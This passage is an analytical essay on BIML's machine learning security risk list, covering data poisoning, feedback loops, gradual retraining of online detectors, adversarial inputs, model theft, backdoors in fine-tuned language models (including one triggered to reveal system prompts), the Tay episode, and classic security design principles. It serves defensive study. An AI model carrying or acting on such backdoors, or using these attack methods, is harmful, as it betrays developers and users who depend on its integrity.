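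Sculley and colleagues were reporting experience and did not count how often such failures happen. Entanglement is still among the strongest arguments on BIML's list for analysing the design. A list of attacks would leave it out because it involves no attack, and a code review could easily miss it because each program works as intended.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a model is trained on its own output. McGraw and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which supposedly learned from web pages that it had translated itself. They call this a rumour in their list of risks, but write that it "once happened" in their list of controls on the next page.

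Google's engineers thought that Google Translate could end up training on its own output. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, developed a way to mark machine translations so that their makers could recognise them later. Translation software had produced about half of the Tagalog–English material in their collection of paired texts from the web. Three years later, Google's Peter Norvig told The Register (2014) that this was "not a big problem yet" and that Google mostly dealt with it by judging the quality of each site. This evidence doesn't show that the loop made Google Translate noticeably worse. The concern has since returned on a larger scale with language models, which train on a web that contains a lot of generated text.

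Loops can also pass through other people's decisions. A shop's model that chooses which products to display learns from customers' clicks, but customers can't click on products it never shows. Sculley and colleagues describe less obvious cases where two separate systems influence each other. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one model changes how that firm trades, which changes the prices that the other model learns from. Neither firm could find this loop on a diagram of its own system. The arrows in BIML's diagram stop at the outputs, so an analyst has to trace separately where they go.

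### Labels and partitions

In supervised learning, the people who label each example with the correct answer have a lot of power over the result. McGraw and colleagues imagine a malicious supervisor who counts every tank in a satellite photograph twice. A model trained on these labels will report double the number of tanks, and it will still score well on a test set labelled the same way. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply companies with fine-tuning data, although nobody has closely studied how practical that would be.

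Splitting data into training, validation and test sets carries similar risks. A model might train on six categories but be tested on only two of them. If the test set is too similar to the training set, it won't reveal that the model has memorised its examples. If it differs too much from the data the model will meet in use, the score won't show how well the model will perform there. A lender that trains a model on older loans and tests it on recent ones matches how it will use the model, which is to predict the outcomes of future loans. But a customer who borrowed twice may appear in both sets, and the model may do well on that customer because it has memorised the earlier loan.

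Randomly dividing data into training and test sets does not remove every risk. In the newsgroup experiment, the training and test posts came from the same collection and had the same telltale headers, so a model could score well on the test by relying on those headers. An attacker who can predict or influence the random numbers used for the division could get poisoned records into the training set and keep them out of the test set. Somebody with direct control over the division could keep every example of one kind of fraud out of both sets, so that the model would never learn to catch it and the evaluation would not reveal the failure.

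### Storage and deletion

McGraw and colleagues ask who has access to stored data and why, as they would for any sensitive database. In machine learning, however, the data also leave traces in the model. A hospital may secure its patient records and then publish a model from which an outsider can extract some of them. For this reason, BIML ranks confidentiality first among its raw data risks.

The same property makes deletion difficult. A company may find that its training data include copyrighted text or illegal images, or a customer may ask it to erase personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The company can easily delete the material from the dataset if it knows where it is, but removing its influence from the trained model generally means retraining without it, which McGraw and colleagues describe as expensive and often infeasible. They suggest that the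 model's internal numbers might become "legally encumbered", but they don't examine the law on this.

Poisoned data raise the same problem. A team that discovers 250 planted documents after training can delete them from its files in minutes, but the model has already learned from them. Graf and colleagues note that the remedy may be to retrain from scratch. Recording where each item came from and which version of the dataset contained it, before training begins, helps in both cases.

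### Do data account for 60% of the risk?

BIML's 2020 report ranks data above everything else in importance but does not quantify the difference. McGraw later did so in an article for Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, though without giving data or a calculation. He attributes "60% or more of overall security risk" to the datasets that a system is trained, tested and operated on, and the rest to the algorithms, source code and other technical parts.

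McGraw can't have calculated the figure as probability times impact, because it is for machine learning systems in general. Counting risks doesn't produce it either, since the first three components and the inputs together have 33 of the 78, or 42%. Six of BIML's overall top ten risks do concern the data that a system learns from or processes: adversarial examples, poisoning, online manipulation, confidentiality, trustworthiness and encoding integrity. But McGraw doesn't give this as his basis, and it wouldn't be independent evidence, because he and his co-authors chose the top ten.

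The share also depends on what counts as data. In the report, McGraw and colleagues include test inputs, operational data and even the model's parameters. Under that definition, stealing or editing a trained model is also a data risk, and 60% may be too low. The article refers more narrowly to datasets, and the share under that definition is unknown.

The unquantified claim is better supported. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived three further stages of training on clean data, and the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on standard tests. An engineering team could therefore make no mistakes after data collection and still release a compromised model, which is a good reason to examine the data first. A percentage of overall risk would also depend on how often such attacks happen compared with, say, stolen passwords, and McGraw gives no figures for that.

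## Risks in training, evaluation and use

A team with clean data can still train a bad model, misjudge how good it is, or put it where an attacker can reach it. BIML counts 40 such risks in the other six components. Some are the same problem at different points in the diagram, and many can arise without an attacker.

### Training that nobody can repeat

McGraw and colleagues rank reproducibility second among the learning algorithm's risks, behind online learning. Published descriptions of models often leave out critical details, and running the same training on a different graphics chip, even one with identical specifications, can produce very different results. Researchers also tend to adjust their own method until it beats an older one that they haven't adjusted as carefully.

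BIML describes the danger of irreproducible training mainly as overconfidence. Arguably, it is a security risk more because a team that can't repeat its own training can't easily notice sabotage. Suppose a lender retrains its model and the approval rate rises by three percentage points. That rise should prompt an investigation if repeated runs on the same data normally differ by a tenth of a point, but it will look like ordinary variation if they normally differ by five points.

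Training also relies on random numbers, for example to set a network's starting values. Most programs compute these with a formula whose results only look random. A sequence that repeats too soon can disrupt learning, and an attacker who can predict the sequence can undermine privacy. Differential privacy, for instance, protects individuals by adding random noise to results. If a hospital has 100 patients with some disease and publishes the figure 103, anyone who works out that the noise was 3 can recover the true count. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to have a security specialist review their use of randomness even where it seems harmless.

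Training can also fail to settle on a solution. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each number in the model in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model with a single number *w* and an error of *w*², so that the best value is 0. Each step replaces *w* with

$$w' = w-\eta\cdot 2w=(1-2\eta)\,w$$

where the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. At *η* = 0.4, each step shrinks *w* to a fifth of its previous value. At *η* = 1, a starting value of 5 becomes −5, then 5 again, and so on for ever. In a real network the search may also stop at a mediocre solution, and BIML suggests random restarts or evolutionary methods as possible remedies.

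### Hyperparameters and insiders

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, and small changes to it can have large effects. In the example above, training works at 0.9, but at 1.1 the error grows with every step. A saboteur would probably avoid such an obvious failure and choose a setting that makes the model slightly worse, or worse only on certain cases. McGraw and colleagues think that hard-to-detect changes to hyperparameters "would make an ideal insider attack". They recommend recording the reason for each setting, locking the setting, and testing how sensitive the results are to it. A team can also learn from those tests which settings most need protection.

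Inference settings, such as those in Google's translation system, are also a target, and an insider can change them after evaluation. For example, if someone then raises a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how often it chooses less likely words, the test results no longer apply to the system in use.

### How to retrain somebody else's system

BIML lists online learning as a risk three times, under datasets, the learning algorithm and the inference algorithm. All three entries describe the same attack, analysed by Kloft and Laskov, in which an attacker gradually retrains the system through its inputs.

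Suppose a detector monitors one measurement and accepts any input within one unit of a centre, which starts at 0. After each accepted input, the detector moves the centre 1% of the way towards that input. An attacker wants it to accept an input at 5.8.

1. The attacker submits an input at 1.00, right at the edge. The detector accepts it and moves its centre to 0.01.
2. The edge is now at 1.01, so the attacker submits an input there. The centre moves to 0.02.
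3. After 500 inputs, each one unit from the current centre, the centre has reached 5.00. The detector now accepts everything between 4 and 6, including the attack at 5.8.

The detector flagged none of the 500 inputs as abnormal when they arrived. Kloft and Laskov proved that if a detector has a fixed memory of *n* points, its centre has moved *i*/*n* radii after *i* attack points. The example applies this result with *n* = 100.

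A detector that never forgets is much harder to move. If it starts with 100 genuine points and gives equal weight to everything it has seen since, moving it by five radii takes at least

$$100\,(e^{5}-1)\approx 14{,}700$$

attack points. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes, which defeats the purpose of online learning. Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule that discards whichever stored point is most similar to the new one, in the hope of keeping a varied memory. In simulations the attack still progressed steadily, and with many measurements per input it went faster than against the simpler rule.

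The figure of 500 is for an attacker who supplies all the inputs. If genuine inputs keep pulling the centre back, the attacker needs more than five sixths of the traffic to move it five radii. However, once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts to reject genuine inputs, which then no longer pull it back. These false alarms can also warn of the attack. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that stops learning and returns to a safe state when false alarms exceed a limit. With a limit of 1% and an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, the expected shift stays below about 0.063 radii.

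McGraw and colleagues suggest a simpler control, periodically resetting the system to a known state. In the example, a reset after every 200 inputs would limit the attacker to two units. It would also discard whatever the system had legitimately learned, and it only helps if the saved state is clean.

Online systems can also fail without an attacker. In catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. McGraw and colleagues consider this less of a problem than it was for the small networks of the early 1990s, but online systems remain more exposed to it. Data may also arrive faster than the system can process them. BIML lists both risks under evaluation, so readers concerned about online learning might miss them.

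### What happened to Tay?

The usual real-world example of such an attack is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. McGraw and colleagues write that Tay learned to converse from raw tweets and became racist as a result. PromptRiskDB has a similar account, in which users skewed Tay's data with offensive language and Tay then repeated that language unprompted to innocent people. The account comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

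People who examined the tweets at the time found a more mundane explanation. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would copy the next message word for word. Ottenheimer looked at tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated, although he published only a small, non-random sample. He cited The Verge as reaching the same conclusion, but left out the next sentence, where The Verge reported that some of Tay's stranger remarks were unprompted.

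Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, followed up Ottenheimer's finding on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) and reconstructed the timing from the message board 4chan. Its users began trolling Tay at 11:00, with little effect. At about 16:50 someone found the command by chance, and five minutes later instructions were on the board. Thomas first wrote that Tay had learned the dictated phrases and reused them, but withdrew the claim because he found no evidence for it. He did, however, find one offensive reply made without the command, a garbled sentence linking the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler. He considered it a typical mistake for a program that generates text from a large collection of text. He suspected that the command was a leftover rule that quality checks should have caught, but he had no access to Microsoft's code.

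PCWorld noted that Microsoft's apology, written by Peter Lee, didn't say how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay had also learned the phrases it repeated. Nearly two years later, Metz and Collins attributed the episode largely to "a simple design flaw" in their New York Times report *To give AI the gift of gab*, namely that Tay was programmed to repeat what people told it.

The command accounts for many of the offensive tweets, and no one has proven that trolls retrained Tay in those 16 hours. Tay's unprompted replies, including one that denied the Holocaust, could have come from text it had learned before its release. Tay is therefore weak evidence for online manipulation and a better example of an ordinary design flaw. The command let strangers publish any sentence under Microsoft's name, and a reviewer could have spotted this without knowing anything about machine learning.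 BIML's list mentions Tay only under public perception, and its point there about damage to a company's reputation holds whatever caused the tweets.

A less famous chatbot fits the theory better. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose bot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. His account is only an anecdote, but he used his logs to trace the problem to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks.

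### Flaws in borrowed models

Many engineers download a base model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples for their own task. McGraw and colleagues call this a transfer situation and describe several ways it can go wrong.

The base model may be unsuitable for the new task. It may contain a Trojan, BIML's term for a model with hidden behaviour that its new owner doesn't expect. Its publisher may supply harmful settings along with it, a risk that BIML considers acute among people who naively think "nobody would ever do that." And if the base model is public, an attacker can study it and develop attacks that also work on the fine-tuned version, without ever seeing that version.

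A Trojan reaches the fine-tuned model because the engineer starts with a copy of all the base model's parameters, including those that produce the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning then changes the parameters to reduce errors on the engineer's examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never causes an error during fine-tuning, so the training doesn't specifically remove it. It may still weaken as the parameters change for other reasons.

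*MetaBackdoor* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning weakened one backdoor. The researchers planted it in a language model while training the model on programming tasks. When the input reached a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives it and normally keeps hidden. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, even though the model was now supposed to output only a category.

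Whether a backdoor survives later training depends on both the backdoor and the training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a broad range of backdoors in agents and reports four outcomes of ordinary fine-tuning: the planted behaviour disappeared, partly survived, persisted, or took another route. It also cites experiments from 2024 in which planted behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, penalises a model for bad behaviour on examples designed to provoke it. This may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

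An attacker can also design a backdoor to last, for example by choosing poisoned examples that push the model's parameters in the same direction as clean examples do, so that later clean training is less likely to undo the change. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* mentions such work, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a suitably hard test for these backdoors. In the test, the new owner fine-tunes the model on clean examples of the poisoned task, then on programming and mathematics, and the attacker does not control this fine-tuning and cannot predict it.

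Testing the base model before fine-tuning can miss a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, includes an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. An engineer could check the downloaded model carefully, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model as intended.

Fine-tuning sometimes removes planted behaviour, but not reliably. BIML was right to list borrowed models as a risk in 2020, and it ranked transfer attacks fourth in its overall top ten. But it offered little help with the risk. It asked publishers to describe precisely what their models do, which a malicious publisher won't do honestly, and it listed no control for Trojans.

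### Can anyone trust the test?

Like the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained, the model in *MetaBackdoor* did well on an ordinary test. It scored 91.55% on the news task, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. The test was a good measure of how well the model sorted news, but it could not show whether the model would reveal its instructions.

The best argument for BIML's decision to treat evaluation as a matter of security is that test results often determine whether a model goes into use, so an attacker who can get a bad model past a test has defeated a security control. Someone inside the company can do the same by choosing test data that makes the model look better than it is, which McGraw and colleagues call "cooking the books".

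Most bad evaluation is accidental. BIML ranks overfitting as the top evaluation risk and adds that an overfitted model is easier to attack, since an input close to a training example may fool it. The evaluation measure can also be too crude. Some language measures treat a sentence as a bag of words and ignore their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score.

Even a sound test becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between models. Suppose an engineer tries 100 hyperparameter settings, all of which produce models with a true accuracy of 80%, and compares them on 1,000 validation examples. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically score about 83%, and the engineer will report a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. This is the "weird kind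 of overfitting" that McGraw and colleagues attribute to hyperparameters. A vendor could produce it on purpose by submitting many versions of a model to a public benchmark and publishing only the best result.

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, has a larger effect. If a model can really answer 60% of a benchmark's questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score

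$$0.2\times 100\%+0.8\times 60\%=68\%$$

McGraw and colleagues recommend public evaluation data as a control, because cheating is harder when everybody can inspect the test. This guards against a team inventing an easy private test. But if a model trains on text from the web, its makers may collect the published questions along with the rest of the training data, perhaps without noticing. A partial remedy is to publish the method and some sample questions and keep the rest private, though outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the private questions.

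An inflated test score is a security problem when the test concerns security, as with a malware detector that has memorised the samples in its test and misses new ones. An inflated score on a translation benchmark is mostly just embarrassing. BIML's entry on bad evaluation data does not distinguish between these cases, so an engineer who uses the list should ask what decision depends on each score.

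### Inputs that fool a model

Adversarial examples rank first among the input risks and first in BIML's top ten, even though McGraw and colleagues complain that the attention they get swamps everything else. A toy example shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose that a program multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above 0. A photograph scores 0.6. The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by

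$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.01=1$$

and the new score is −0.4. No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range, but the program no longer reports a stop sign. Real networks are much more complicated than this, but they too combine thousands of inputs, so many small changes can add up.

BIML calls the weak spots that such attacks exploit "blind spots" and suggests better representations as a partial control. A simple encoding gives each word its own slot, so "awful" is no closer to "terrible" than to "teapot". An encoding such as word2vec places words with similar uses near one another, so swapping in a synonym is less likely to cause an error. Adding random noise to training data sometimes helps a model generalise, but other problems require removing noise. There is no general rule for how much variation a model should ignore, and BIML lists this balance as a separate model risk.

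An attacker doesn't always need to calculate so carefully. Political dissidents and people trying to pass an identity check have a stake in a system's input, and they often control part of it. An attacker can also make the input useless by adding enough noise to the surroundings. McGraw and colleagues suggest much the same controls as for raw data, mainly sanity checks and several different kinds of sensor.

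### Leaks and stolen models

Some algorithms are a poor choice for confidential data. The *k*-nearest neighbours algorithm classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples, so a hospital that used it for diagnosis would have to keep patient records on the server that answers queries.

Besides training data, a model's outputs can reveal the model itself, a risk BIML calls "steal the box". Suppose the lender's score were a constant plus a weighted sum of 20 numbers on the application form. An attacker who submitted 21 sufficiently different forms and saw the exact scores could solve 21 equations for the constant and the 20 weights, which are the whole model. Nobody can solve a large neural network this way, but an attacker can collect many of its answers and train a copy on them.

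BIML's control is to "watch the output that you provide", but it doesn't explain how. MITRE ATLAS more specifically recommends limiting the number of queries and making the outputs less informative, for instance by showing fewer results or less precise numbers. Query limits would hardly protect the lender, because 21 applications is normal for a loan broker. Rounding the scores would make the copy less accurate, but it would also make the scores less useful to honest users. Confidence scores involve a similar trade-off. McGraw and colleagues also suggest logging queries and reviewing the log for leaks, though a log that records everything is also a privacy risk.

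The owner of a remote service can be a threat to its users. A drug company that sends molecules to somebody else's model reveals which molecules it is interested in, even if the service works as promised. BIML calls this "user risk". A system's own engineers can easily overlook it when they analyze risks, because they are the people the user would have to worry about. McGraw and colleagues also recommend hosting experimental systems separately from production systems.

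### Between the model and the user

The top-ranked output risk is that an attacker changes the output before it reaches the user, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. For example, an attacker who gets between a lender's scoring program and the loan officer's screen can change "reject" to "approve". In ordinary software, somebody might notice that the answer didn't follow from the input, but when nobody fully understands the model, people may mistake a strange answer for one of its quirks. A digital signature on each output would reveal changes made on the way, but it wouldn't catch the model's own errors.

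McGraw and colleagues list this inscrutability under both the inference algorithm and outputs, with a separate output entry for unexplained decisions. They argue that opaque systems are much easier to attack than transparent ones because failures are harder to notice. Transparency does help with detection, but a dishonest applicant could also use a detailed explanation of a failed loan application to learn what to change. The lender might reasonably give its own staff the full explanation and applicants a shorter one.

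The remaining output risks are mostly consequences of other entries. A successful adversarial example produces a wrong category, and looped output is the same feedback loop as looped input, described from the output side. Two more risks concern lost trust, either in one system after an attack on its outputs or in machine learning as a whole. BIML's example of lost trust in the whole field is a generative model that produces uncomfortable sounds or images. An engineer can do little about the reputation of an entire field, and BIML offers no controls for any of the output risks.

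## System-wide risks, controls and design principles

McGraw and colleagues say that ten of BIML's risks emerge only in the system as a whole or between its components. The list is their answer to a problem McGraw called unsolved in 2006, that secure components can still form an insecure system. Shostack + Friends Blog treats the ten as a second threat analysis and finds them more uniform than the component risks. They still seem rather varied, since some are technical failures where components connect and others concern what people believe about the system.

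### Trusting the system too much or too little

BIML lists discrimination first among the system-wide risks. Suppose a lender leaves race out of its loan records, but applicants' postcodes are closely related to it. Analysts who check the dataset and the model separately will find accurate postcodes and good predictions. The harm comes when the lender uses those predictions to decide who gets a loan. McGraw and colleagues call the use of biased systems illegal in some contexts and irresponsible in all of them.

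Every model makes errors, and users who don't understand this may trust a model too much or lose confidence in it too easily. If they treat its output as certain, they are less likely to notice an attack on the model. If they didn't expect errors, they may abandon the model after a bad one, even if it does better than whatever it replaced. BIML gives the example of self-driving cars that kill pedestrians. Telling users the error rate helps with both problems. A loan officer who knows that the model misjudges one applicant in 12 has a reason to check odd scores, and less reason to give up on the model after one default. Misunderstandings can also spread to the public and to lawmakers, as Microsoft learned with Tay.

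*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes between first-order risks, which come from the system itself, and second-order risks, which result from them. BIML's list mixes the two. Lost confidence and bad publicity, for example, are mostly consequences, and an engineer can reduce them only by dealing with their causes.

### Failures where parts join

Errors can grow as they pass from a model into a larger decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $6,000. Two models are each 95% accurate, misjudging 50 of 1,000 applicants. The first rejects 50 people who would have repaid, losing the lender $25,000 in profit, while the second approves 50 people who default, losing it $300,000. The models would look equal in an evaluation that reports only accuracy. McGraw and colleagues use the term "regret" for the loss that such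 an evaluation misses. They also warn that another program may store a model's guess and later treat it as a fact.

If the components run on different machines, an attacker may be able to alter data sent between them. This can matter even when the data is public. *Software security principles* (McGraw and Viega, 2000) gives the example of a website that shows stock prices. Someone who tampers with the prices can trick people into buying or selling, though few users would think public prices need protection. The site can leave the prices unencrypted and attach a message authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so that the receiver can detect changes. The same measure would protect prices sent to a trading model.

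Mixing data with commands is another risk where components connect. If an applicant types a database command into the "employer" box, a badly built service may run it instead of storing it. BIML's entry also covers how the interface checks who is calling it and how it handles the timing of requests, both standard concerns for any software interface.

Insider attacks aren't specific to machine learning either. But poisoned data are hard to spot, so an employee who subtly biases the training set may never come under suspicion.

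The last risk is denial of service. McGraw and colleagues warn that an organisation may be unable to recover from the failure of a machine learning system even if it still has all the data. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that retraining may produce a different model, and another is that people may have forgotten how to do the work by hand.

### When most alarms are false

BIML's "cry wolf" entry is about systems that raise so many alarms that people stop looking. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. In a million events there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

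$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.0001\times 0.99}{0.0001\times 0.99+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.0098$$

or about one in 100. If the engineers had tested this detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 99% of its alarms would have been correct. Nothing is wrong with the detector as a component. It becomes nearly useless when somebody connects it to a stream of events in which attacks are rare.

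Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same calculation for a medical test and then for a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

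Detecting more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. In the first example, catching all 100 attacks instead of 99 would leave that share at about 1%, while cutting false alarms to 0.01% of harmless events would raise it to nearly 50%. Even that may be too low. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. An attacker could exploit this by setting off harmless alarms until the staff ignore them.

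### Which risks have controls?

BIML's list for every component except outputs ends with controls. A recount confirms that these 26 controls cover few of the risks.

| Part of the system | Printed risks | Risks with their own control | Generic controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Datasets | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | 5 | 0 |
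| Evaluation | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Inputs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Inference algorithm | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Outputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| System as a whole | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **79** | **18** | **7** |

The other 19 controls are attached to 18 risks, or 23% of the printed entries. Only two entries in BIML's top ten, online manipulation and data confidentiality, refer to a risk that has its own control. Adversarial examples and poisoning have no controls of their own, although some controls for other risks would help against them.

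The count somewhat understates BIML's advice, because some of it appears in the descriptions of the risks. BIML recommends cryptographic sources of randomness in one entry and mentions differential privacy in another. The controls also vary in how much they tell an engineer. An engineer can follow "Lock in hyperparameters" and check that it was done, but "Protect your data sources if you can" and the advice to make extracting data from the model difficult are goals without methods. One generic control is to design the features of the data by hand so that they are consistent. BIML acknowledges that this conflicts with deep learning, whose appeal is that the network finds the features itself.

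A risk listed without a control may still be serious, and there may still be a way to reduce it, as digital signatures on outputs show. Users of the list should add a column for controls and fill it in for their own system, including the system-wide risks. The lender might write down how many alarms its fraud team can investigate in a day and who will assess loans if the model fails.

Other sources can help supply controls. Microsoft's guidance on AI risk assessment groups controls by life-cycle stage and includes monitoring, incident management and disaster recovery, which would cover some of BIML's system-wide risks. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* describes a process, based on US government standards, for choosing controls to match specific AI threats.

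### Ten old principles

The second part of BIML's report focuses more on design than on particular risks. It presents ten principles that McGraw and Viega published as articles in 2000 and in their book the following year. McGraw and colleagues trace them to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which discussed computers that many people shared. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that designers needed rules of thumb because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight, plus two from physical security that applied to computers "only imperfectly". They thought the principles "serve best as warnings", meaning that designers should re-examine any part of a system that violates one.

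Only about half of BIML's ten have a clear ancestor in the 1975 paper:

| BIML's principle | Nearest 1975 principle | Advice for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weakest link | none | Start with what is easiest to attack, often the data |
| Practise defence in depth | none | Protect training data in several ways at once |
| Fail securely | Fail-safe defaults | Take care with what a failed or uncertain answer reveals |
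| Least privilege | Least privilege | Cut off access to training data after training |
| Compartmentalise | Least common mechanism | Build real barriers between components |
| Keep it simple | Economy of mechanism | Choose algorithms that the engineers understand |
| Promote privacy | none | Assume that the model reveals something about its data |
| Hiding secrets is hard | Open design | Expect attackers to copy a model by querying it |
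| Be reluctant to trust | Complete mediation, loosely | Check outside data and tools, and other components |
| Use community resources | none | Use public models and datasets, but check them first |

Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly set privacy aside. BIML dropped their principle that security measures must be easy to use, which is a loss because BIML's list of risks includes ignored alarms.

Smith (2012) reviewed how the 1975 principles had fared and found that least privilege and open design were thriving but simplicity was not, because companies add features to sell new versions of their products. Simplicity is even harder to achieve in machine learning, which BIML concedes "seems to defy" the principle. Smith also found that most analysts had come to accept the two doubtful principles, which were to compare the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has, and to keep reliable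 records of break-ins. BIML left both off its list, but making data extraction take more resources is an example of the first, and logging queries is an example of the second.

### The weakest link

McGraw and Viega originally pointed out that attackers rarely try to break encryption and instead look for an easier way in, such as a buffer overflow on the machine where the data are already decrypted. In machine learning, the easier way in may be the public web pages that a model will learn from. A firm that spends its whole security budget on the finished model's interface would then leave its training data unprotected.

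McGraw and colleagues suggest thinking of data as money and asking where it comes from, who stores it, whether somebody could slip in counterfeits, and how it might leave. The answers differ between systems. A stranger can't easily get at the lender's ten years of loan records, but anyone can fill in an application form, so the form is probably easier to attack.

According to BIML, the weakest link matters where defences don't overlap, so the principle of securing it is compatible with defence in depth, in which several defences together can be stronger than any one of them. Restricting access to a training set, for example, doesn't stop somebody from extracting records through the trained model. BIML recommends anonymising the data as a second layer and checking each user's query history as a third. Neither layer is strong alone, because anonymised data can sometimes be traced back to people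 and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

### Privileges and compartments

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. McGraw and Viega give Sendmail, a Unix mail program, as an example of a violation. Sendmail needed full control of the machine only briefly at startup, to claim the network port on which mail arrives, but it never gave that control up. An attacker who later found a flaw in Sendmail could therefore take over the whole machine.

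A machine learning system may keep access to data it no longer needs. A lender's training program, for example, needs the loan records, but the program that scores new applicants doesn't. If the lender removes access to the records after training, someone who breaks into the scoring server will find the model but not the records. This protection is only partial, because the model retains traces of the records. It also doesn't suit online systems or *k*-nearest neighbours models, which need their data during use.

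The lender should keep the records because it may need them to retrain the model or investigate suspected poisoning. BIML separately recommends version control for datasets. An archive that the scoring server can't reach would be a sensible place to store the records.

Access limits work only if barriers enforce them. McGraw and colleagues warn that the stages of a data pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, and that many teams put everything into one software container with no barriers inside. Even if the lender's diagram has nine boxes, programs that all run under one account share a single compartment. An attacker who takes over the script that fills in missing incomes can overwrite the model. Separate accounts would stop this, though McGraw and Viega caution that a system with too many compartments becomes unmanageable.

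Compartments are less effective against bad data. A poisoned loan record can pass through every barrier because each program is supposed to accept loan records. BIML compares compartments to the sealed chambers of a submarine, which keep water from spreading, but the comparison fails when harmful data looks just like normal data.

### Failing securely

Systems are often least secure when something goes wrong. McGraw and Viega describe a shop whose card reader checked each purchase for signs of fraud unless the card's magnetic stripe was damaged. In that case the shop took a paper imprint and usually checked nothing, so a thief could avoid the fraud check by ruining the stripe with a magnet. Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy was to refuse access by default. A rule that wrongly refuses someone gets fixed because they complain, but one that wrongly lets people in may go unnoticed.

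A classifier has no natural way to abstain. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes an insurer's model that puts people into three categories: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the model receives the records of someone who is merely short-sighted, it still assigns one of the three categories, and its output doesn't show that it has failed.

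One solution is to withhold answers when the model's confidence is low, as Papernot and later McGraw and colleagues recommend. But Papernot notes that an attacker can adapt to the threshold, and can often change an input so that the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. High confidence only means that no other category the model was trained on fits the input better. He suggests checking instead whether the training examples that the model represents most similarly have the same label. Any such filter will also refuse some honest users, probably most often those who are unlike most people in the training data. For a lender, a filter meant to make the system fail securely could therefore add to discrimination.

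### Should a system reveal its confidence?

A confidence score helps an honest user judge how far to rely on an answer. A loan officer should treat a 51% chance of repayment differently from a 99% chance, but may approve both loans if the system doesn't show the number. BIML warns that people may use a system without scores "idiotically".

An attacker can use the same score as a guide. Suppose the lender has a free online estimator that approves anyone who scores at least 0.50, and a dishonest applicant scores 0.41. The applicant tries 20 small lies, one at a time, and none is enough by itself. If the estimator returns only yes or no, the applicant gets 20 rejections and learns very little. If it shows scores, the applicant may see that three of the lies each add 0.04. Assuming the effects add up, telling all three raises the score to 0.53, which is enough for approval. Scores can also leak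 training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have already seen.

The advice to fail securely can support either flagging a doubtful answer or withholding it. Flagging the answer protects the person who relies on it but also informs anyone probing the system. Withholding it gives away less, though a refusal still reveals that the model had low confidence. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that their principles sometimes conflict. They leave this case to the engineer, who should consider how sensitive the predictions are and how far to trust the user, and they recommend documenting the decision.

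This is fair advice for the lender, which can show scores to its staff and only decisions to applicants. It doesn't solve the problem for a public service where anyone can open an account, because the operator can't tell honest users from attackers and has to choose one level of detail for both.

### Was Papernot writing about operations?

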